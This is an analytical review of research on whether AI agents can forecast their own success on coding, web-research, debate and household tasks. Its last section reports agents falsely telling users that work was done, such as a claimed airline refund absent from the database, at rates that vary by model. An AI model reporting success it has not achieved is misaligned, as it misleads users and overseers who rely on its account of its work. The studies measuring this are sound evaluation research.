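If one model is poor at ranking tasks by how likely it is to succeed, relying on agreement among several models does not solve the problem. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the forecasts three models made before starting agreed on 87% of the tasks, but were right on only 13% of those.

When models agree that they will finish a task, that is evidence of success only if they would agree less often on tasks they fail. If three forecasters each picked 95% of the tasks at random and gave those a forecast above 50%, all three would fall on the same side of 50% for about 86% of the tasks. The real models may have shared some insight, but optimism alone could produce almost exactly the agreement that Kaddour and colleagues observed.

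When the three models agreed, they must nearly always have been predicting success, because Gemini's forecasts averaged 99% and at most two or three of them could have been below 50%. The models also had access to the same bug reports and code. If a clear description makes a repair look easier than it is, it can mislead all three at once, and the third forecast then adds little to the first two.

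The 13% figure understates the accuracy of individual predictions. It is lower than every model's success rate, which suggests that an agreement counted as correct only if all three models solved the task. Each model alone would have been right on 22% to 35% of tasks if it had always predicted success.

The models' forecasts agreed less often when Kaddour and colleagues had the models look for bugs in finished patches. The forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, which made it possible for them to agree on failure. Since most attempts failed, some of this improvement would have appeared even if looking for bugs had given the models no information about which patches were bad.

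### Easy tasks, good attempts and late steps

Every attempt at a task begins with the same information, so a forecast made before work starts can rank successes above failures only by how difficult the tasks are. The AUROC of these forecasts therefore measures how well a model recognizes tasks that are hard for it. Hathidara points out that the AUROC of forecasts made during an attempt can also reflect how well the attempt is going and how close it is to ending.

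To separate these influences, Hathidara had 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models attempt 128 household tasks several times each in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The models gave a forecast with every action. Without extra training, the smaller model succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts and the larger in 36.9%.

The pooled figures in the table mix all three influences. The between-task figures isolate difficulty, the within-task figures hold it constant, and the depth-matched figures hold both difficulty and step number constant. The step-number rows rank earlier steps above later ones without using the agent's forecasts.

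| Comparison | Steps included | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| Step number only, pooled | All | 0.817 | 0.755 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Step number only, pooled | First three | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.456 |
| Depth-matched within-task | All | 0.633 | 0.616 |
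| Pooled | First only | 0.562 | 0.599 |

Over whole attempts, step number alone predicts success better than either model's forecasts. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so most late steps belong to failures, and a rule that gives early steps a higher chance of success than late ones appears to predict the outcome. Restricting the comparison to the first three steps removes this advantage, since nearly every attempt gets that far.

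In those early steps, both models distinguished hard tasks from easy ones well but were much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. The 7B model's within-task AUROC was 0.606, with an interval of 0.515 to 0.696, on the 20 tasks that had both successes and failures. The larger model's was 0.456 on 22 tasks, which is consistent with chance.

Even the between-task figure of 0.825 overstates how well a single forecast can tell a user which tasks the agent will finish. It is based on the average forecast from several attempts at each task, and averaging removes much of the noise. Individual forecasts from the same steps score 0.689.

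By the third step the agent has acted and seen what happened, so this result is also not strictly an in-advance one. The 7B model's constant 50% forecasts in the smaller 64-task test came at the first step, before any feedback. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next token. With random sampling, the forecasts varied a little and reached 0.562, which Hathidara attributes to noise around a nearly constant value. The interval of 0.530 to 0.600 allows for a slight real signal, but most of the model's ability to recognize hard tasks appeared only after its first action.

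That ability can still save work. Hathidara averaged the forecasts from the first three steps of each task and kept the half of the tasks with the higher averages. The 7B model succeeded in 36% of its attempts at those tasks, compared with 20% overall, so that half would contain about nine-tenths of the successes. Where a few actions take little time or compute, a user could start every task and drop the half with the lower forecasts after three steps.

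### Predicting failure without watching the agent

The confusion between hard tasks and bad attempts also affects research on programs that predict an agent's failure from a record of its work. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined this research in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using collections of repeated attempts. Most of the predictors they tested are programs separate from the agent, so the results are more about what can be predicted about agents than what agents can report about themselves.

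Two tasks from Django, a web framework, illustrate the problem. An agent attempted each ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the attempts themselves gives every attempt at the easier task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the harder one a 90% chance. Of the 100 ways to pair a failure with a success, it ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.900. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt has the same score.

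In a large collection, almost every pair behaves like the pairs across the two Django tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the pooled AUROC as

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

where w is the share of success-failure pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In their main collections w was at most 0.00068. At that value, improving from chance to perfect foresight within tasks would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0003. A pooled score can therefore reveal almost nothing about whether a predictor recognizes a failing attempt.

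On 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama models, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. The same kind of predictor reached 0.974 on 67,074 attempts by a single Qwen model. These figures give a rough idea of how good a forecast made before the attempt could be. Such a forecast can't be expected to reach 1, because an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same task, but it could score far higher than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

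A user rarely has records of earlier attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also trained a simple predictor on word frequencies in the bug report and the repository's identity, and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. It reached an AUROC of 0.598 on the Llama attempts and 0.616 on the Qwen attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 could search the whole repository, yet their forecasts scored only 0.62 and 0.64. The comparison is loose because the tasks and agents differ, and the simple predictor had learned from past outcomes while the two models had not. Still, the simple predictor's results show that an AUROC just above 0.6 requires no understanding of the code and no self-knowledge.

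More elaborate predictors do better with information available before a task starts. Ge and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, estimated task difficulty from features of the task and reached 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.786 from the problem statement alone. Agents' advance forecasts are thus weak partly because agents fail to use available evidence, and not only because the outcome of future work is uncertain.

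Knowing which tasks are difficult helps in choosing which to attempt, but stopping an attempt early requires knowing that this particular attempt will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded attempts under a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With 2 million tokens for 500 coding tasks, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking them by another model's success rates, adjusted for each task's average token use, solved about 167, close to the 173 solved by a policy that used the agent's true success rates. Part of the gain came from choosing tasks that needed fewer tokens, since taking the tasks in turn ignored token use.

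Stopping attempts early did not help in the replays, where the early monitors reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In the collection where the researchers tested this directly, stopping attempts after five turns helped only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. No replay used the agent's own stated forecasts, so it is unknown how many more tasks a user would solve by using those forecasts to rank them.

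### Better results on reasoning problems

Models can rank problems much better than this in other settings. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for its chance of solving competition mathematics problems in a single attempt, before it had seen an answer. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.859. With the bell-curve forecasts of the earlier example, that would put about 30 of the 35 successes in the half of the list with the higher forecasts, compared with about 21 at an AUROC of 0.62.

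Several features of the experiment may have made ranking easier than it is for coding agents. The problems span ten levels of difficulty. In a related test, the researchers gave the model each problem's labeled difficulty after it had answered. If the model also saw the label before stating its confidence, part of the ranking came from the people who wrote the labels. The model reasons before it replies, so it could have worked on a problem before stating its confidence. Barkan and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off for their short tasks to prevent this. Only 329 of the 423 test problems had a usable estimate, and the missing ones may not be typical.

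Yang and colleagues used the forecasts to decide how much computation to spend. The model made one direct attempt if its confidence was at least 70%, and otherwise went through several rounds of self-correction. This approach solved 78.0% of the problems at an average of 45,000 tokens each. When the model instead chose directly among four methods that used increasing amounts of computation, it solved 73.8% at 71,300 tokens.

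Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% at 47,600 tokens, so using the forecasts to choose which problems to self-correct saved only about 5% of the tokens. Self-correcting a random nine-tenths of the problems would have used about as many tokens as following the forecasts and solved roughly 76.5%. The forecasts' advantage of 1.5 points is well within the uncertainty of the experiment. Even a good ranking may be of little use when self-correcting every problem takes few extra tokens.

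Evidence also suggests that models have more information about their chances of success than their stated confidence reflects. In *No Answer Needed*, researchers recorded the numerical activity inside open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each model had read a question but before it produced any output. They then fitted a simple formula to this activity to predict whether the answer would be correct. A formula fitted on trivia questions also worked on other kinds of knowledge questions, and it predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

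For agents, such internal signals have the same problem as every other signal that ranks tasks by difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied similar formulas to the internal activity of two agents during the first ten turns of coding tasks. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance, although the repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same activity.

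## Revising the forecast while the work is under way

Before work starts, an agent can base its forecast only on how hard the task looks. Once it has read files, run commands and hit errors, it has evidence about this attempt and should revise its forecast. In experiments on coding and web research, agents do revise their forecasts, often by tens of points, but most of the changes poorly predict which attempts will succeed.

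### How a sound forecast moves

Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success and is about to run a test that it thinks has a 75% chance of passing. It will raise its forecast to 75% if the test passes and lower it to 15% if the test fails. Weighted by how likely they are, these two forecasts average 60%, which matches its current forecast. If they averaged 70%, the agent should already be forecasting 70% before it runs the test.

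More generally, let p_t = P(Y = 1 | h_t) be the forecast after step t. By the law of total probability, averaging P(Y = 1 | h_{t+1}) over everything that the next step could reveal gives back P(Y = 1 | h_t), so

E[p_{t+1} | h_t] = p_t

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecast for a single task can swing widely, but the average over many tasks should not drift in a predictable direction.

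The same rule limits how forecasts can move on successes and failures. Let p be the current forecast, s the average next forecast on attempts that will succeed, and f the average on attempts that will fail. Then p·s + (1 − p)·f = p, so if s is above p, f must be below it. Sound revision raises the average forecast on attempts that will succeed and lowers it on attempts that will fail. In the example, s is about 71% and f about 43%.

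This assumes that the starting forecast is right. If the agent forecasts 60% but its true success rate, b, is only 40%, it will meet more bad news than it expects. Its average next forecast will be

b·s + (1 − b)·f = p − (p − b)(s − f)

which is 54% here. An overconfident agent that reads its evidence correctly therefore becomes less confident on average, by its overconfidence multiplied by the gap between the two groups. It does not become more confident on average, and its average does not fall below the true success rate.

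In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property to test whether belief revisions are rational. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), and prove that under rational updating, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. For example, someone watching two fair coin tosses starts with a 25% belief in two heads, which is an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

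When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. The test detects beliefs that tend to revert toward 50%, but it would miss a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75%. The average change in the forecast is more useful for agents, which mainly err by being too optimistic.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to language models that revise a belief by reasoning or debating. In many models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, the starting belief predicted how the model would revise it, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. Those models were reasoning about questions, whereas a coding agent also receives test results and error messages that could correct its forecast.

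### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Debates are a good test of overconfidence because exactly one side wins, so the average chance of winning is 50% whatever the topic. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning. The average forecast rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a forecast of at least 75%.

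Neither side could read the other's speech from the current round, so the two had slightly different information. Two sound forecasts could therefore add up to more than 100% in a single debate, but not as often as these forecasts did. In about 62 of every 100 debates, both sides were confident, which makes 124 confident forecasts and 62 winners. Even if each of the other 38 debates had one confident side and that side always won, confident sides would win only 100 times out of 162, or 62% of the time, well short of 75%.

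Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. When models were told that their opponent was equally capable, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. The rise cannot be justified by one side of a motion being easier to argue, because the average includes both sides of every debate. In another version of the experiment, asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points.

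The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and a model in a debate gets no feedback comparable to a failing test. An agent working on a repository does get such feedback, so its forecasts could be less overconfident.

### Agents that grow more confident as they work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked coding agents for a forecast after every tool call. They ran ten model settings, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. A setting is a model with a particular amount of hidden reasoning, so GPT 5.1 appears twice, once with hidden reasoning and once without.

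The instructions stressed calibration. They told the agent that the task might be impossible and that the researchers were evaluating its forecasts, not its success. After each call, the agent saw how many calls it had used and was asked to estimate its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left.

Contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected, most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse, although the researchers had expected training in reasoning to encourage models to correct their course.

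The average forecast can rise even if no forecast changes, because tasks drop out of the average as agents finish them. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by carrying forward the last forecast on each finished task, so that the average covers every task at every step. The Sonnet models were overconfident at the start and their average forecast still rose, which therefore means that they misread their evidence or gave it the wrong weight.

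Their AUROC improved over the first steps and later fell below its starting value. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. These invented averages illustrate the effect:

| Point in the attempt | Tasks it will solve | Tasks it will fail | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After call 1 | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| After call 10 | 88% | 66% | 22 |
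| After call 60 | 90% | 87% | 3 |

At call 10, the forecasts distinguish successful runs from failed ones fairly well. By call 60, the forecasts for failed runs have risen to match those for successful runs, so the early forecasts are more informative even though the agent has more evidence later. A sound forecaster's estimates would not rise in both groups, as these did.

The number of calls an agent had made may have been a useful sign that it would fail. In Hathidara's household tasks, failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, and step number predicted the outcome better than the agents' forecasts did. If coding attempts follow the same pattern, an agent on its 60th call should usually be less confident than it was on its tenth.

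Most of the OpenAI models improved at ranking as they worked, but GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning did not. In four of the ten settings (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT 5.1 without reasoning, and o1), AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call. Several Sonnet models also recovered when they reflected on their submitted work, though this is a different kind of judgment from forecasting midway.

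Agents may see little evidence that they are failing. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven leading models. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often remained hidden until the agent could no longer recover. An agent that sees no errors can reasonably become a little more confident, but it should lose much more confidence when an error does appear, so that the rises and falls cancel out over many tasks.

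*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple model of how confidence could rise without good reason. A language model settles on a hypothesis early, and the text it then generates tends to agree with that hypothesis. If stated confidence depends on how consistent the text is, confidence rises as the text gets longer, while the chance of being right stays the same. This explanation is an assumption about reasoning rather than a finding about agents, and it doesn't account for test results that could overturn the hypothesis.

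### Observers that lose confidence

By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work went on. They used a separate copy of the model to make the in-progress forecasts.

| Model | Success rate | Forecast at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
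| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". All three models started with forecasts that were too high, so lowering them was a move in the right direction. The size of the fall should depend on how well the evidence separates successes from failures, and here the evidence barely separated them. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout.

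Claude was overconfident by 31 points at the first checkpoint. By the earlier formula, a five-point gap between the groups would justify lowering its average forecast by at most roughly 31 × 0.05, or 1.6 points. The average fell by 41 points, to 10 points below Claude's success rate. It must have matched that success rate of 27% at some point between the last two checkpoints, even though the forecasts ranked attempts hardly better than chance.

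Claude's forecasts fell more on the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A user who stopped the attempts whose forecasts fell most would have done slightly worse than one who stopped attempts at random. Kaddour and colleagues call the weak correlation between the drop and the outcome a partial exception to their finding that the doubt was uninformative, although the forecasts should have fallen more on the failures.

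Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. With only 22 successes among 100 tasks, random forecasts would produce an AUROC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of experiments, so the increase is weak evidence that the trajectories helped Gemini distinguish successes from failures.

Once the work was finished, reviewers using Claude gave the patches an average 61% chance of success, compared with 17% at the last checkpoint. The reviewers saw the patch but not the trajectory, so the increase was not one forecaster revising its estimate. Still, a user who asked at every stage would have received average forecasts of 64%, 58%, 37%, 17% and 61% for the same set of attempts.

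### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for a forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate observer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticize it. An observer reading the same false starts has made no such commitment.

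The prompts may have pushed the forecasts in the same directions. Kaddour and colleagues told the observer to look for signs of confusion and consider whether the approach was sound and the agent had found the root cause. An observer looking for confusion will probably find some in any long attempt, even a successful one. Barkan and colleagues asked only for a probability, though their instructions warned that the task might be impossible.

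Differences in how the two studies treat finished work could also partly explain why forecasts rose in one and not in the other. By the later steps in Barkan and colleagues' data, the average includes many forecasts that agents made as they submitted their work, when they presumably thought they had fixed the problem. Kaddour and colleagues' last checkpoint comes at 75% of the trajectory, so none of their in-progress forecasts concern finished attempts.

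The experiments also used different models and tasks. The rising forecasts came from Claude Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified, and the steepest fall came from Claude Opus 4.5 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Neither experiment varied these factors separately. A direct test would have the working agent and an observer answer the same question about the same trajectories.

The direction of the drift therefore depends on the setup and is a poor basis for general claims about agents. A more basic fault is that Sonnet's forecasts moved the same way on successes and failures, and so did Opus's.

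### Changing course in web research

Agents that search the web show a sharper contrast between the middle and end of an attempt. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh require persistent searching in English and Chinese, respectively, and the third set contains text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls, and stated its confidence at each step.

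Halfway through, the AUROC of this confidence averaged 0.60 across models and question sets. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through and rose to 0.85 at the end. At the halfway point, neither measures based on the model's output probabilities nor classifiers that combined several signals did any better. Average confidence at that point was 77%, while the success rate was 31%.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak midway forecasts to path switching, which means abandoning one line of search for another.

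One example is the question of which school headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels.

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Search again with similar terms | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
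| 4 | Switch to a search combining both clues | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence was lowest just before it found the right page. A rule that stopped attempts when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one at step 4.

Li and colleagues detected switches of approach by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp attempts, 70% of BrowseComp-zh attempts and 37% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. The true shares are probably higher, because the search found only about three-quarters of the switches marked by hand. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last switch, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

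Harder questions cause more switching, but difficulty does not fully explain why forecasts improve after the last switch. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, GLM-4.7's AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it, and it rose similarly on easy and hard questions. However, steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the attempt, when the agent may have found an answer it can check. Midway forecasts were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most attempts contained no detected switch.

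The 77% is not strictly a success forecast, because the main prompt asked whether the current step would find relevant information. Two alternative prompts asked about the final answer and gave the same pattern of AUROC in a smaller test. But they asked for the chance of success along the current path, which leaves out the chance that the agent will switch to a better one.

In web research, the agents' confidence moved in the right direction at the end of an attempt. It rose by 15 points on correct answers and fell by 6 on incorrect ones, compared with its average over the first 70% of the attempt.

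Coding agents gave more useful forecasts midway. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three models' forecasts had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues detected switches in only half of these attempts, and suggest that changing course is hard because changes to files persist. But the AUROCs were already 0.66 to 0.76 when the attempts were 20% complete, so the agents may mostly have recognized hard tasks early and then learned little more about how the attempt was going.

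Trajectories can contain warning signs that the agent's confidence does not reflect. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 look for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp attempts. Halfway through, this signal had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### Shopping, websites and household tasks

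Overconfidence also appears outside coding and research. Matsnev tested five models on online shopping, simulated websites and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of benchmark and prompting method. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step exceeded its success rate under every method and on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. This was true whether the method kept the agent's earlier confidence ratings in its context or left them out.

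These ratings concern the agent's latest action, so they are only an indirect measure of its expected success. Matsnev also shows that a summary of such ratings can easily mislead. On the household tasks, the geometric mean of all the ratings in an attempt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the ratings with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. The geometric mean of random numbers tends to fall as the list gets longer, and failed attempts were longer, so the summary mostly measured the length of the attempt.

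Asking for forecasts during the work might also distract the agent. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the most elaborate. Matsnev attributes this to a limited reasoning budget, but a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

### Stopping, continuing and restarting

Weak midway forecasts make it hard to know when to intervene. Li and colleagues compared two methods for web research. One makes the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90% and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. The restarted agent also had an answer to rule out, so better timing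 may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded coding attempts. Instead of using the agents' stated forecasts, they trained separate programs to predict failure from the first part of an attempt. After 20,000 tokens, these programs were no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.50). In the main collection, 88% of attempts had run a test by then, but only 33% had edited any code, so there was often little to distinguish one attempt from another.

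Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated restarting the attempts with the worst predictions, under a fixed token limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, this solved up to two percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share at random. Nearly all of the gain came from not restarting attempts at easy tasks, rather than from identifying bad attempts. In 216 of the 224 configurations tested, letting every attempt continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average than either kind of restart.

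A restart also discards whatever the agent has learned about the repository. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that stops attempts early but passes their edits to the next attempt. With one model, this approach raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it to 66.8%.

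## Judging finished work and declaring success

Forecasting should become easier once the work is finished, because there are no more actions to predict. If an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, the best advance forecast is 50%. A finished patch will either pass the hidden tests or fail them, so a reviewer who fully understood the code and the requirements could forecast close to 0 or 100%. Even a reviewer who learned nothing from the patch could still base a forecast on the task itself. Reviews of finished patches should therefore rank successes above failures at least as well as advance forecasts do.

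Kaddour and colleagues found no such improvement. A review by a separate copy of the model took 12.7 steps on average and cost $0.23. The researchers let the reviewers read files but not run code, to keep them from seeing test results.

| Model | Success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
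| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts were still too high by 34 to 55 points. Among reviews of failed patches, 72% put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

AUROC was lower after the attempt than before it for all three models, but the differences are not statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the reviews run from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both include 0.5, the score for random ranking. Kaddour and colleagues call the shared direction suggestive, but if seeing the patch had no effect on ranking, all three scores would still fall by chance about one time in eight, and more often if the models misjudge the same tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the models rank tasks worse when reviewing a patch than when forecasting in advance. The intervals do rule out a strong ability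 to tell good patches from bad ones.

If reviewers got information from the patch that the advance forecasts lacked, combining their estimates with those forecasts should improve the ranking. Averaging the two gave an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.57 for Claude, no better than the advance forecast alone. Taking the higher of the two gave 0.68, 0.51 and 0.65, but with 100 tasks the gains for GPT and Claude are too small to distinguish from noise.

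Gemini's average forecast fell by 22 points after it saw the patches, but its forecasts still ranked successes above failures no better than chance. Its reviews clustered near 100%, so the lower average probably reflects a minority of very low forecasts. A reviewer that gave 100% to a random 77 of the 100 patches and 0% to the rest would have an expected Brier score of 0.65, the same as Gemini's.

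### A plausible patch for qutebrowser

The dark-mode task in qutebrowser shows how a patch can mislead a reviewer. The advance forecast was 45%, because the agent could not look up the exact name of a Chromium setting. After the attempt, the reviewer gave the patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed. The reviewer had noted that the patch added the new option and handled different versions of the underlying software, and had concluded that the "logic seems sound".

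Nothing the reviewer noted shows whether the name was right. A patch with the wrong name could look just as orderly, and the reviewer could not run the browser to check. The original risk therefore remained, whether or not it caused the patch to fail.

By Bayes' rule, raising a forecast from 45% to 82% requires evidence about 5.6 times as likely to come from a successful patch as from a failed one. A patch that looks sound is much weaker evidence if the agent's failed patches usually look sound too. For example, if 95% of its successful patches and 80% of its failed ones look sound, a sound-looking patch should raise the forecast only from 45% to 49%.

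Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch shifts the reviewer's attention from how hard the task is to how plausible the code looks. The averages only partly support this, since seeing the patch raised GPT's average by three points and lowered the other two. The two qutebrowser forecasts also came from separate copies of the model, so some of the 37-point difference could be random variation.

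### Better rankings in web research

Agents that search the web are much better at ranking their finished work. The final confidence that Li and colleagues collected had an average AUROC of 0.85. In four of six comparisons, it also ranked attempts better than measures of agreement among eight attempts at the same question. Both exceptions were on Humanity's Last Exam.

These agents were still very overconfident. Their final confidence averaged 65%, while about 31% of attempts succeeded. The ECE was 0.34, equal to the overconfidence, so the forecasts were too high across the whole range. Claude's reviews of coding patches were also 34 points too high, but their AUROC was only 0.55. A user could correct the web agents' forecasts by learning how often attempts succeed when the agents state 90% confidence, but the same correction would not help with Claude's reviews, because they barely distinguish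 good patches from bad ones.

A user could, for example, reject every web-research answer with a final confidence below 90%. In the data from Li and colleagues, 88% of the answers below that threshold were wrong, and they made up 76% of all wrong answers. At the average failure rate of 62% in that data, about a third of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can check a web-research answer against the question. The question about the headmaster who became an ambassador gives several clues, and a wrong answer will usually conflict with at least one of them. By contrast, a bug report may not mention every behavior that the hidden tests check, so an agent can satisfy everything in the report and still fail the tests.

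This explanation is an inference, but some of the results fit it. Averaged over the five models, final AUROC was 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.85 on its Chinese counterpart, where each answer is a fact that the model has to find. It was 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it may be harder to find a page that confirms an expert-level answer.

Coding itself does not seem to prevent models from telling success from failure. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.0, Li and colleagues measured final AUROCs of 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87 for three models, about as high as in web research. Those forecasts came from the working agents, which could run commands and see the results. In four of ten settings, the working agents that Barkan and colleagues tested also ranked tasks better after submission than at the start. The reviewers in the patch experiment, by contrast, could not see the trajectory or run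 the code.

The command-line tasks may also be easier to rank because they vary more in difficulty. AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.76 when attempts at these tasks were a fifth complete, so only part of the final AUROC comes from judging the result. Letting the patch reviewers run code on the same 100 patches would show how much being able to check the work matters.

### Saying that a task is done

Most agents are not asked for the probability that they succeeded. They report on their work by sending a closing message or choosing an action that ends the run. This report is all or nothing, so it cannot show whether the agent was 55% or 99% sure. An agent may also stop because it has run out of ideas rather than because it believes it succeeded.

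Researchers measure false declarations of success either as a share of failed tasks or as a share of success claims, and the two figures can be very different. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks and claims success on 10 of those failures and on all 80 successes. It has misreported half of its failures, but only 11% of its claims are false. If it instead fails 80 tasks and claims success on 40 of them and on all 20 successes, it has still misreported half of its failures, but two-thirds of its claims are false.

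*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured the share of failures that agents reported as successes. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which eight models were tested on tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. In one type of false success, an airline agent tells the customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

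Of the 1,730 failed conversations, 36% ended with a false claim of success and 44% with an admission of failure or a handover to a person. The rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 30 to 35% for the two Claude models and 40 to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes long reasoning before it replies, but in its false successes it tended to use this reasoning to justify why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

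Most of the conversations succeeded, so only a small share of the claims of success were false. If every successful conversation ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims were false.

False claims accounted for just under half of the failures in airline and retail service but 3% in telecom support. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain with this feature and it also differs from the others in other ways.

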